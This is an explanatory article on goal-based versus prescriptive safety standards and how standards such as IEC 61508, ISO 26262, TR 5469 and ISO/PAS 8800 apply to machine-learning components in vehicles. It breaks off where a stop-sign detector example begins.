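# Goal-based and prescriptive safety standards for machine learning

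## What distinguishes a goal-based standard from a prescriptive one?

A prescriptive safety standard specifies the techniques, steps or design features a developer must use. A goal-based standard specifies what the developer must achieve and requires the developer to show that their chosen methods achieve it. Regulators have used both kinds for decades, and both now apply to machine learning, where engineers train software on data instead of programming its behaviour by hand.

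Bishop, Penny and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, use a cliff to illustrate the difference. A goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling over the edge, while a prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure, and the owner knows in advance what will pass. But an owner who builds the rail has complied even if a toddler can crawl under it. Under the goal-based rule, the owner may build a wall, move the footpath or close the site, but must then persuade the inspector that the choice works, which takes more skill from both of them.

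### Safety cases, risk and integrity levels

UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a course text from the United Nations trade body, separates voluntary product standards from mandatory product regulations. A voluntary standard can still bind a company if a regulator refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract. A product conforms when it meets the requirements. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, uses "conformity assessment" for the procedure that determines whether a product conforms, such as laboratory testing or certification. The assessor is the person or body, ideally independent of the developer, that makes this judgement.

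Under a goal-based standard, the assessor usually judges a safety case, which is the documented claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as that a train can stop within 800 metres on wet rails. The evidence might be braking tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the tests to the claim, perhaps that the test track was at least as slippery as any on the route. Bishop and colleagues distinguish direct evidence, such as the braking results, from backing evidence, such as the instruments' calibration records, which gives reason to trust those results. Their paper describes SW01, a draft British rule for air traffic software, which called for a second, independent argument where the stakes were highest.

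An "acceptably safe" system may still carry residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all the safety measures, and somebody has to decide how much of it to accept. British law mostly uses the test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, traces the test to a 1949 court judgment. A company must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A company need not spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but it must spend that sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, ALARP can require a company to adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth.

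HSE inspectors usually judge whether a company has done enough by comparing its precautions with recognised good practice. If a new technology has no recognised good practice of its own, the company follows whatever existing practice does apply and works out from first principles whether it could reasonably do more.

A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher grade cuts the rate by a factor of ten, so SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Bishop and colleagues put the limit of convincing tests at roughly 10⁵ hours between failures, or about eleven years of operation, which reaches only the least strict end of SIL 1. The least strict end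 of SIL 4 would need 10⁸ hours. Partly because testing cannot confirm such low rates, software standards require stricter development methods for the higher grades, often listed in tables of techniques, and developers provide evidence of careful work instead of a measured failure rate.

### One requirement written four ways

A rule can be more specific than a bare goal but less prescriptive than the rail requirement. The rules below, invented for illustration, are for a camera system that detects pedestrians for an automated car. Its operational design domain, the conditions under which it should work, is city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night.

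| Type of requirement | How it might read | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technique | The developer shall train the detector on images of which at least 30% show night scenes. | The training records |
| Numerical performance target | The detector shall find at least 99.9% of the pedestrians in a specified test set. | The test result |
| Required management process | The developer shall investigate every missed pedestrian that test drivers report, and approve a correction before release. | Whether the procedure exists and staff follow it |
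| Goal with argument | The developer shall reduce the risk from missed pedestrians as low as reasonably practicable throughout the operational design domain, and shall justify this in a safety case. | Whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims |

The first requirement is easy to check, but the 30% figure is only a guess about what makes a detector work at night. If the guess is wrong, the developer can meet the requirement and the car will still fail to detect people.

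The performance target leaves the developer free to choose the means. Decker's (2018) review for the British government, *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, therefore counts performance targets as a form of goals-based regulation. But the target still fixes the measure and the passing score in advance, and the measure can mislead. If one in 2,000 pedestrians in the test set uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses every wheelchair user but finds everyone else scores 99.95% and passes.

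Decker puts process requirements in a separate category, management-based regulation, because they concern how a company plans and checks its work. They suit a regulator who cannot measure the outcome and who oversees companies that differ widely. A diligent company can follow the process above and still release a poor detector if its test drivers never meet the situation in which the detector fails.

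A goal-based standard that requires a safety argument covers wheelchair users and untested situations in principle, because the developer has to justify safety across the whole domain. But someone still has to notice gaps in the argument, and an assessor who never thinks of wheelchairs may accept one that leaves them out.

Standards usually combine several of these types. Becht (2010), in *Moving Towards Goal-based Safety Management*, calls IEC 61508 very prescriptive and cites Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard, as goal-based. These labels describe each standard's main emphasis. Bishop and colleagues note that a developer can use compliance with IEC 61508 as one piece of evidence in a goal-based safety case, though it will probably need support from tests, analysis or field experience of the product itself.

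### How British regulators moved towards goals

Two inquiries did much to move British regulators towards goal-based standards. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the committee's report, counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed rules under them. One set governed a method of making lead compounds that industry had abandoned. New factory regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to law.

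The committee also doubted that detailed rules dealt with the main causes of accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and attributed only 50 of 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations. The inspectors thought further regulations would not have prevented most of the rest, which came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. The committee recommended that regulations should state objectives wherever practicable, and that methods for meeting them should appear separately in guidance that officials could revise quickly.

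The same committee saw strong evidence that specific rules had helped reduce accidents at power presses, though it could not prove that they had. Reported accidents at the machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, after the government introduced regulations for them in 1965. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) quotes evidence in which the Trades Union Congress refused to accept a general duty of care in place of specific requirements. The unions later joined employers in urging the government to legislate, and the Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974, with "reasonably practicable" as its central test.

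Offshore oil had a separate regulator, the Department of Energy. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fires destroyed the North Sea platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, criticised the operator and the department, whose inspectors had visited the platform the month before and missed obvious deficiencies. According to Vielvoye (1990), who covered the findings for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, Cullen objected that many safety regulations imposed solutions where they should have set objectives, and that they had fallen behind the technology. Cullen also saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of wider safety.

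Cullen proposed that each operator write a safety case for each installation. According to the energy secretary's statement in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, each case had to cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to a later HSE evaluation.

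Even this reform kept some prescription. Cullen wanted regulations that mainly set goals, but he also recommended lifeboat places for 150% of the crew and smoke hoods that protect the wearer for at least ten minutes. Fixed requirements like these settle questions such as lifeboat capacity before a fire starts. Some critics thought the reform kept too little prescription. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, complained that oil companies dismissed any specific target as old-fashioned and used the language of goal-setting to keep wide discretion.

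### Arguments for and against each approach

Bishop and colleagues draw three objections to prescription from the two inquiries. First, a company that has carried out every listed action has met its legal duty, so if an accident follows, people blame the rules and whoever wrote them. Responsibility for safety shifts to the regulator, although in law it belongs to the company. Second, rules are based on past experience, so when an industry keeps changing its designs, they may not fit the new ones and can even create dangers. Third, rules reflect what was best practice when officials wrote them, and may eventually prevent companies from adopting something better.

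The second objection also assumes that the innovator is better placed than the regulator to make a new design safe. The innovator certainly knows the design better, but whether that knowledge leads to safety also depends on the innovator's incentives and on whether anybody yet understands how the design fails. The authors had an interest in the approach too, since two worked for the aviation regulator that was drafting SW01 and the other two for Adelard, a consultancy with its own software for building safety cases.

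They acknowledged, however, that some contractors working under earlier goal-based defence standards struggled to construct a reasonable argument or find convincing evidence for it. Safety specialists often arrived after the design was complete and had to justify choices they would not have made. Sometimes nobody had kept the records, such as hours of operation, needed to calculate a failure rate from a history of faults. The authors also could not settle how much evidence was enough. SW01 had five levels of rigour, and they wanted a novel design or an inexperienced contractor to move a project to a higher level, but they could not find a procedure for this that was fit to publish.

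Decker illustrates the difference with driving. A regulator who wants safe motorways can set a limit of 70 miles per hour or require people to drive safely at all times. With the limit, the regulator decides in advance what safe driving means, whereas the general duty leaves each driver to decide on the road, and a police officer may disagree afterwards.

Much of what Decker lists as advantages and disadvantages of each approach follows from this difference in timing. Rules decided in advance are predictable, which makes companies readier to invest. They are also cheap to enforce, treat everyone alike and make the regulator clearly accountable if they fail. But they go out of date, forbid some harmless conduct, miss some harmful conduct and encourage companies to look for loopholes. Goals let a company use what it knows about its own product and try cheaper or better methods, and they still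 apply when technology changes. But a company may not know whether it has done enough until after an accident, when an official judges it with hindsight. Small firms may have to pay consultants to tell them what a goal requires. The regulator can also come to rely on the industry's own experts to define compliance, and Decker notes that some scholars regard accountability as the "Achilles heel" of the approach.

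Both prescriptive and goal-based regulation have been blamed for well-known failures. A US presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident concluded that regulation had produced "rule-following automatons". In New Zealand, critics partly blame goal-based building rules for some 42,000 leaking homes, which cost an estimated $11.3 billion. These cases are anecdotal, and Decker found little systematic research comparing the two approaches.

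Decker also reviews theoretical work on when each approach fits. Prescriptive rules work well where companies are similar and the same situation keeps recurring, because the regulator can work out the answer once and apply it many times. Goals work better where technology changes quickly and companies know much more than the regulator. Catastrophic risks also favour prescription, because the threat of punishment may not deter a company that could cause far more damage than it could pay for. A regulator therefore has reasons to choose both approaches for a fast-moving technology that could cause a catastrophe.

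### Goals in law and detail in standards

Since 1985 the European Union has tried to limit many of its product laws to essential requirements, which state in general terms what a product must achieve. For example, a machine's maker must prevent dangerous contact with moving parts. European standards bodies then write harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission. One of these standards specifies how far a guard must be from the danger, depending on the size of the openings a hand or arm could pass through.

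Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. The standard remains voluntary, but a manufacturer who uses another method must demonstrate from scratch that it satisfies the law. Robens's committee had admired a similar arrangement in British air pollution law, which required factories to use the "best practicable means" while the chief inspector published standards that were presumed to meet that duty.

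The law in this arrangement is goal-based, but most companies experience it as close to prescriptive because following the listed standard is the cheapest and safest route. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, offers the same presumption to developers of high-risk systems. The result then depends on what the standard's writers know. Standards for machine guards can draw on measurements of human arms, but nobody has comparable data on how many images of wheelchair users make a pedestrian detector safe.

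### What is different about machine learning

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, and a reviewer can trace each safety requirement to the lines of code that implement it. SW01 made this tracing one of its main objectives. The developers of a pedestrian detector instead choose a mathematical model with adjustable values, often many millions of them, and collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with those marks and adjusts the values until the errors are small. The values together determine the detector's behaviour, but no single value corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check.

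Often there is no complete specification to check a machine learning model against. Engineers can specify exactly when a valve should close, but they cannot describe every way a pedestrian might appear to a camera, such as half hidden by a van, carrying a mattress, or lying in the road. Developers instead train the model on examples, and it may learn something they did not intend, such as detecting pedestrians only near crossings. It can then miss a person even though every part of the car works as designed. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken.

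Test results for a learned model are most reliable for conditions like those in the test. A detector that does well in Californian sunshine may do badly in Norwegian snow, and the developers may not know in advance which differences matter. Retraining the model on new images of wheelchair users may help it detect them, but it can also change how the model responds to cyclists, so the developers cannot simply reuse the evidence they gathered for the previous version.

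## Why do established software safety standards fit machine learning poorly?

Many companies that build safety-related electronics follow IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Both standards assume that engineers first write down what the software must do and then program it. Developers of a learned component work from examples instead. They cannot produce some of the evidence these standards require, and some of the evidence they can produce does not show whether the component is safe.

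### From hazard to technique table

Suppose a company is developing emergency braking for a driverless car. Under ISO 26262, its engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing the ways a malfunction could hurt someone, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian. They rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in the situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which is the road-vehicle counterpart of a SIL and runs from A to D. Failing to brake on a city street gets the strictest level, D, because it could kill someone, city driving is routine, and nobody is at the wheel to intervene.

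The engineers then set a safety goal for each hazard and break it down into requirements for hardware and software. For each stage of software development, tables list techniques and grade each one for every ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the table for handling errors, where "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation either way.

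| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Graceful degradation means that a failing system gives up less important functions to protect the critical ones. Independent parallel redundancy can mean running two differently designed programs that do the same job.

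Each stage produces documents called work products, such as a requirements specification or a test report. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case that draws on them. An auditor checks whether the team followed the process, and an assessor judges whether the result is functionally safe. At ASIL D the assessor must be independent of the department that did the work, and at SIL 4 IEC 61508 calls for an assessor from a separate organisation. The standards therefore prescribe the process and the documents. They also strongly steer the choice of techniques, because a developer may replace a listed method with another but must justify the choice.

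Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, identify the principle behind this arrangement as the idea that enough rigour in development reduces the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The tables define how much rigour is enough. An assessor who accepts the principle infers the product's safety from how it was developed. This inference is reasonable if the listed methods prevent or catch the kinds of fault the product is likely to have. For hand-written software, decades of engineering experience suggest that they do.

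### How IEC 61508 grades artificial intelligence

The software architecture table in Part 3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 makes no recommendation for or against artificial intelligence at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives complexity as one of the main objections.

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A developer may still use the technique, but must record the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The entry's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it concerns software that uses AI to predict or correct faults in a running system. Analog Devices nevertheless treats it as guidance on AI in general. A pedestrian detector does a different job, so on a literal reading the table has no grade for it. All the other tables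 would still apply, and they cause more trouble for its developers.

### Full coverage from a single test

Several of the tables list measures of how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of its decisions' possible outcomes that occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D, also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. In hand-written software, these measures can reveal that no test has run the lines that handle, say, low objects.

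They reveal much less about a neural network, a type of model built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs after multiplying them by learned numbers called weights. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero. A toy pedestrian detector could have two such neurons, *a* and *b*, which take an object's height *h* and width *w* in metres:

- *a* = max(0, *h* − 2*w*)
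- *b* = max(0, *h* − 2)
- score = *a* − 3*b*

The car treats any object that scores above 0.5 as a pedestrian. Neuron *a* responds to tall, narrow shapes, and neuron *b* responds to anything taller than two metres.

| Object | *h* | *w* | *a* | *b* | Score | Car's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Pedestrian |
| Lamp post | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | −4.4 | Not a pedestrian |
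| Wheelchair user | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not a pedestrian |

A test with only the standing adult runs every line of the program. Programmers normally write one routine for all the neurons, which computes a total and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The adult produces one positive total and one negative total, so the same test also covers both branches of that routine. It satisfies MC/DC too, because the decision has only one condition. One test therefore achieves 100% on all three measures, even though the car still does not recognise a wheelchair user.

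If training had produced a weight of 1 instead of 2 in the first line, the wheelchair user would score 0.6 and the car would recognise them. The program stores the weights as data, so this change would not alter any code or any coverage figure.

Researchers have proposed coverage measures for the network itself. Salay and Czarnecki mention neuron coverage, which counts the neurons activated by at least one test, and think that such measures could serve the purpose of the original ones. The toy detector gives some reason to doubt this. The lamp post alone activates both neurons, so the tests can reach full neuron coverage, again without including a wheelchair user.

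### Which ISO 26262 methods transfer?

Salay and Czarnecki checked whether every software requirement in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 made sense for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and proposed changes or additions where one did not. A new edition of the standard came out a few months after their report. They assumed that machine learning would implement individual components inside a conventionally designed system. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands would fit the standard even less well, because it has no separate components to specify and check.

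They counted 83 methods in the standard. The table gives their verdicts on some of the main groups.

| Group of methods | Number | Does it transfer to machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines, such as naming conventions | 8 | Not directly, though three could make a model easier to interpret |
| Design principles for components, such as avoiding global variables | 10 | No |
| Detecting and handling errors in the architecture | 10 | Yes, but some need at least a partial specification |
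| Testing of components, such as deliberately injecting faults | 5 | Four do, some with changes |
| Structural coverage | 3 | Not directly |
| Verification of components, such as inspection | 8 | Mostly, but several depend on people being able to interpret the model |

The 2017 paper, which used a slightly lower total of 75 techniques, found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for individual components did not apply to machine learning at all.

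Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much verification and testing would remain usable given two typical problems with learned components: nobody can fully specify the task, and nobody can interpret the trained model. They gave each highly recommended method a weight of two and each recommended method a weight of one, then calculated the share of the total weight belonging to methods that would still work. In the error-handling table above, for example, the weights at ASIL D are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so a developer who could not use redundancy would keep four sixths of the total. They averaged the results over the four ASILs.

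| Situation | Verification that survives | Testing that survives |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector usually has both problems. A method that fails under either problem also fails under both, so at most 26% of the verification and 52% of the testing could still apply. These figures depend on two researchers' judgement of which methods apply, and on weights taken from the standard's own grades, which do not measure how many faults each method catches.

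Even the testing methods that transfer to machine learning can produce awkward results. Engineers accept a very low rate of random hardware failures because such failures cannot be eliminated. Software does not wear out, so under ISO 26262 the team must treat every failed test as serious and assess it carefully. A trained detector normally gets some of its test images wrong, and retraining it on those images may introduce new mistakes.

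### Gaps under the principles of software safety

Replacing a standard's unsuitable techniques might not be enough to make it fit machine learning. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, software safety researchers at the University of York, set out what they considered the common core of software safety standards: four principles about the software and one about confidence, which engineers call "4+1". Machine learning makes all five harder to satisfy.

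The software's safety requirements must address the ways it could contribute to a hazard. For a pedestrian detector, Salay and Czarnecki can offer only partial definitions of a pedestrian. An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Almost all pedestrians are under eight feet tall, but that doesn't distinguish them from most postboxes.

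Established standards require engineers to preserve the intent of safety requirements as they add detail. In machine learning, much of that detail is in the training data. A requirement to detect every pedestrian in a car's path becomes, in practice, an instruction to match the labels on a finite set of images. Dangerous situations are often rare in such a set. The training algorithm may also count a missed child directly ahead as no worse than a missed adult on a distant pavement, unless the developers specify otherwise.

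The developer then needs evidence that the finished software satisfies its requirements. Tests of a learned model give an estimated error rate. As Salay and colleagues point out, even an accurate estimate may differ from the rate a car experiences over a finite period on the road, and the estimate holds only for conditions like those in the test.

The fourth principle requires developers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour introduced by the design. A reviewer can search a program for a timing error or an unexpected interaction between two functions, but a learned model may instead have picked up a misleading cue. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of an image's average pixel value, which could happen to correlate with the presence of pedestrians in a particular data set. A model that relied on it would pass the tests for the wrong reason. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers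 analyse why each test passed or failed, but this depends on tools that can explain a model's outputs faithfully.

Finally, confidence in all of this should be proportionate to the software's contribution to risk. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 therefore require more methods at higher integrity levels. For machine learning, Salay and Czarnecki found in 2018 that most good practice was neither agreed on nor documented. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, still found no generally agreed norms for safe practice with AI. Without such norms, nobody can say which extra methods would justify moving a learned component from ASIL A to ASIL D. The IET recommends that developers use alternative safety arguments to show that they meet the aims of the existing standards, and that they take a precautionary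 approach where the consequences could be severe.

### What technique tables do well

A developer who replaces technique tables with a free-form argument loses some advantages. The tables preserve lessons from experience. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes exists because the practice confuses reviewers and hides bugs, and a new engineer can follow it without having to learn this from an accident. The tables also make audits easier to compare. An assessor who examines two suppliers against the same list can quickly see what each left out, whereas two safety cases may divide up the problem in completely different ways.

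A table can also keep an unproven technique out of a critical function, or at least require the developer to justify it before the product is sold. Salay and Czarnecki propose a similar barrier for machine learning, in which developers should use conventional programming for any safety requirement they can specify completely. Nobody can completely specify how to recognise a pedestrian within ten metres, but engineers can specify how to detect an obstacle within ten metres using radar and laser sensors. If the car only has to avoid a collision, obstacle detection is enough. The learned detector can then do less critical work, such as helping the car drive more smoothly within the limits set by the programmed component.

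*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts how an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's sensors had detected an obstacle, but its software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system that Volvo had installed. A rule to brake for any obstacle in the car's path would have had the advantage of not depending on what the obstacle was, although a crude version would also make cars brake for drifting plastic bags.

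If a learned detector finds more pedestrians than any alternative, a table that discourages its use will lead to more deaths until a committee revises the grade. Salay and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the tables would specify the intent and maturity of a technique instead of its details. The rule about variable names, for example, would become a requirement to use accepted techniques for making the implementation clearer. This would remove the bias towards conventional programming, but it would work only where specialists have accepted some techniques for machine learning, and on many points they have not.

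### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, was a first attempt by the two international standards bodies to connect AI with functional safety. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

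TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can assure it. In Class I, they can apply existing functional safety standards. This might be possible for a model that is based on a well-understood physical relationship and whose workings people can check. In Class II, existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the system the properties it needs. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

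The report combines these classes with usage levels, which describe what the AI does. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A detector that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses worn brake sensors for a technician |
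| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates part of the braking software |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A tool that helps design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that leads the car into more emergencies |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A music recommender on a separate computer |

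Class I technology can follow existing standards at any usage level, and AI used at level D needs no special safety requirements. The difficult cases are Class II and III technologies that make safety decisions. For Class II, TR 5469 divides the work into acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. At each stage, developers decide which properties the system needs, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for success. This is closer to a goal-based approach than a technique table is. For a Class III technology at level A1, the classification mainly serves as a warning that developers have no adequate method to choose.

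TR 5469 describes AI as a model, which contains knowledge, combined with an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. According to the report, the algorithm itself has no functional safety role, and developers can often assure it with the existing methods of IEC 61508. Ladkin, a specialist in safety-critical systems, objects that this description of AI does not fit every kind of system.

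Ladkin compares this with an experimental NASA F-15 aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces so that a pilot could keep flying after some of those surfaces had failed. The adaptive controller takes the algorithm's place in this system, but it contains the neural network and gives commands directly to the aircraft, so a wrong command can cause an accident. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address adaptive controllers, although they were among the first safety-critical uses of machine learning.

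Ladkin calls the difference between predictions and commands irreconcilable, but also acknowledges that the report mentions prediction only as an example of an output, which weakens the objection. Ladkin also complains that the report leaves "model" and "algorithm" undefined, though the published version does define "AI model". The objection about the algorithm's safety role is stronger, because an engineer who followed the report's description could apply conventional methods to the component that most needs new ones. Ladkin adds that courts may treat even a purely informative document as evidence of how the profession thinks engineers should work.

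ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, a technical specification that will contain actual requirements. They originally planned a single document with both requirements and guidance, but on 6 May 2024 they deleted that project and registered a separate Part 1 for the requirements. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples. BSI, the British standards body, says in its *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 that AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the series together.

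According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Its scope includes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI tools that engineers use to develop safety functions. Developers will use it alongside existing functional safety standards, so it will add to the technique tables of IEC 61508 without replacing them. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. By then the car industry already had its own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, which requires a safety argument for AI components in road vehicles.

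## How does ISO/PAS 8800 build a safety argument for a learned component?

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), does not prescribe in detail how to make AI safe in a car. Its introduction explains that this was not possible because vehicles use AI for a wide range of purposes with different safety requirements, and because the state of the art is changing rapidly. The specification instead concentrates on principles for a safety argument, which it calls an assurance argument, and each developer has to construct one for its own project. ISO published the document as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which it can issue faster than a full International Standard.

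### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a detector's weights. ISO 21448, often called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), deals with functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken.

An insufficiency causes harm only when the car meets a triggering condition. A camera that performs poorly in glare may work well all day and then fail when the car turns towards a low sun. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for such combinations. They sort the situations a car could meet by whether each is hazardous and whether it is known. They can deal with the known hazards by improving the design or restricting the operational design domain. They have to test widely to find the unknown ones, for example in long road trials.

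ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model that links insufficiencies in an AI system to their sources, such as gaps in the training data. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO 21448 does not apply to this controller because it does not need to understand the car's surroundings.

Engineers have to work out which standard governs which part of a system. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* for an AI model that estimates the charge left in a car battery. ISO 26262 covers the complete function and its conventional parts, including ordinary software that prepares the sensor readings. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system that contains it. They did not need ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras.

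Vehicle engineers analyse hazards for the whole vehicle, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and pass safety requirements down to the AI developers. A missed stop sign may do no harm if the car also has a reliable map of junctions, so engineers cannot judge the danger by studying the detector alone.

### The lifecycle, from requirements to re-evaluation

Clause 5 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets the conditions for claiming conformity. Clauses 7 to 15 each set general requirements and end with a list of work products. The eight annexes are informative, so a developer can conform without following their guidance. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, lists many of the mandatory requirements, which ISO marks with the word "shall".

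**Safety requirements.** The developer first defines the input space, meaning the conditions and data formats that the component must handle. Each detailed requirement must trace to something the vehicle engineers specified or assumed, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. The developer must also justify the set of requirements as reasonable. If the component meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developer must report this to the vehicle engineers, who might add a sensor or keep the car off certain roads. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that insufficiencies discovered during operation also feed into the requirements.

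For the architecture, the developer must explain why the chosen AI technology can meet the requirements, define "sufficient" measures to reduce the risk from its errors, and argue that those measures work. Annex G suggests some measures. In the August 2024 draft, these included redundancy, data augmentation and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output (ISO, 2024).

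One common measure is a runtime monitor. In the battery example, a simple conventional program checks voltage and temperature and blocks the AI's estimate if it could lead to dangerous overheating. Skoglund and colleagues explain that engineers can develop such a simple component to a high integrity level, which they could not do for the AI model. But the monitor must be able to intervene for every type of model failure. Otherwise, some safety requirements still apply to the model, and the developer has to produce evidence about it.

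The developer must plan how to collect, check and maintain the datasets, and must analyse them for gaps that could cause the component to violate a safety requirement. For example, a pedestrian dataset might include no wheelchair users at night. The developer then writes requirements for the dataset and traces each to a safety requirement. Established software standards have no real equivalent to this process.

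For verification and validation, the developer must test the AI components separately where possible, test the integrated system, and set pass or fail criteria for every test case. The evidence must cover both conformity to the requirements and the absence of unintended behaviour. The developer must derive test cases from good practice, including a suitable combination of methods from ISO 26262. Of the requirements Hawkins lists, this comes closest to prescribing techniques, but some of the older methods don't suit neural networks. For example, engineers may group inputs that a program should treat alike and test one from each group. This is unreliable for a neural network, which may recognise one image and miss another that looks almost identical.

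When a test fails, engineers carry out a safety analysis. They assess how dangerous the error is, look for its cause in the requirements, the data or the model, and choose a remedy. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that engineers can reuse or extend established techniques such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

The developer starts the safety argument early and adds evidence at each stage. Clause 8 covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the balance between numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the argument. For the battery, Skoglund and colleagues describe an independent assessor who confirms that appropriate safety measures exist and that test results show they work. Annex B contains an example argument with "assurance claim points", which mark places where the developer should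 give extra reasons to trust an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. Since the annex is informative, a developer may structure the argument differently.

Clause 14 covers collecting field data during operation, assessing new risks and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. A retrained model needs validation and approval before it goes into cars.

The specification thus prescribes certain work and requires the developer to document it. It leaves the developer to argue that the measures are "sufficient" and the test cases "adequate", and the assessor to judge that argument.

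### A stop-sign detector, step by step

Hawkins, who co-wrote the 4+1 principles of software safety, illustrates one pass of the lifecycle with a stop-sign detector. The detector receives video frames from a car's camera, draws a box around each sign and labels its type. Other software combines these results over time and decides whether to brake.

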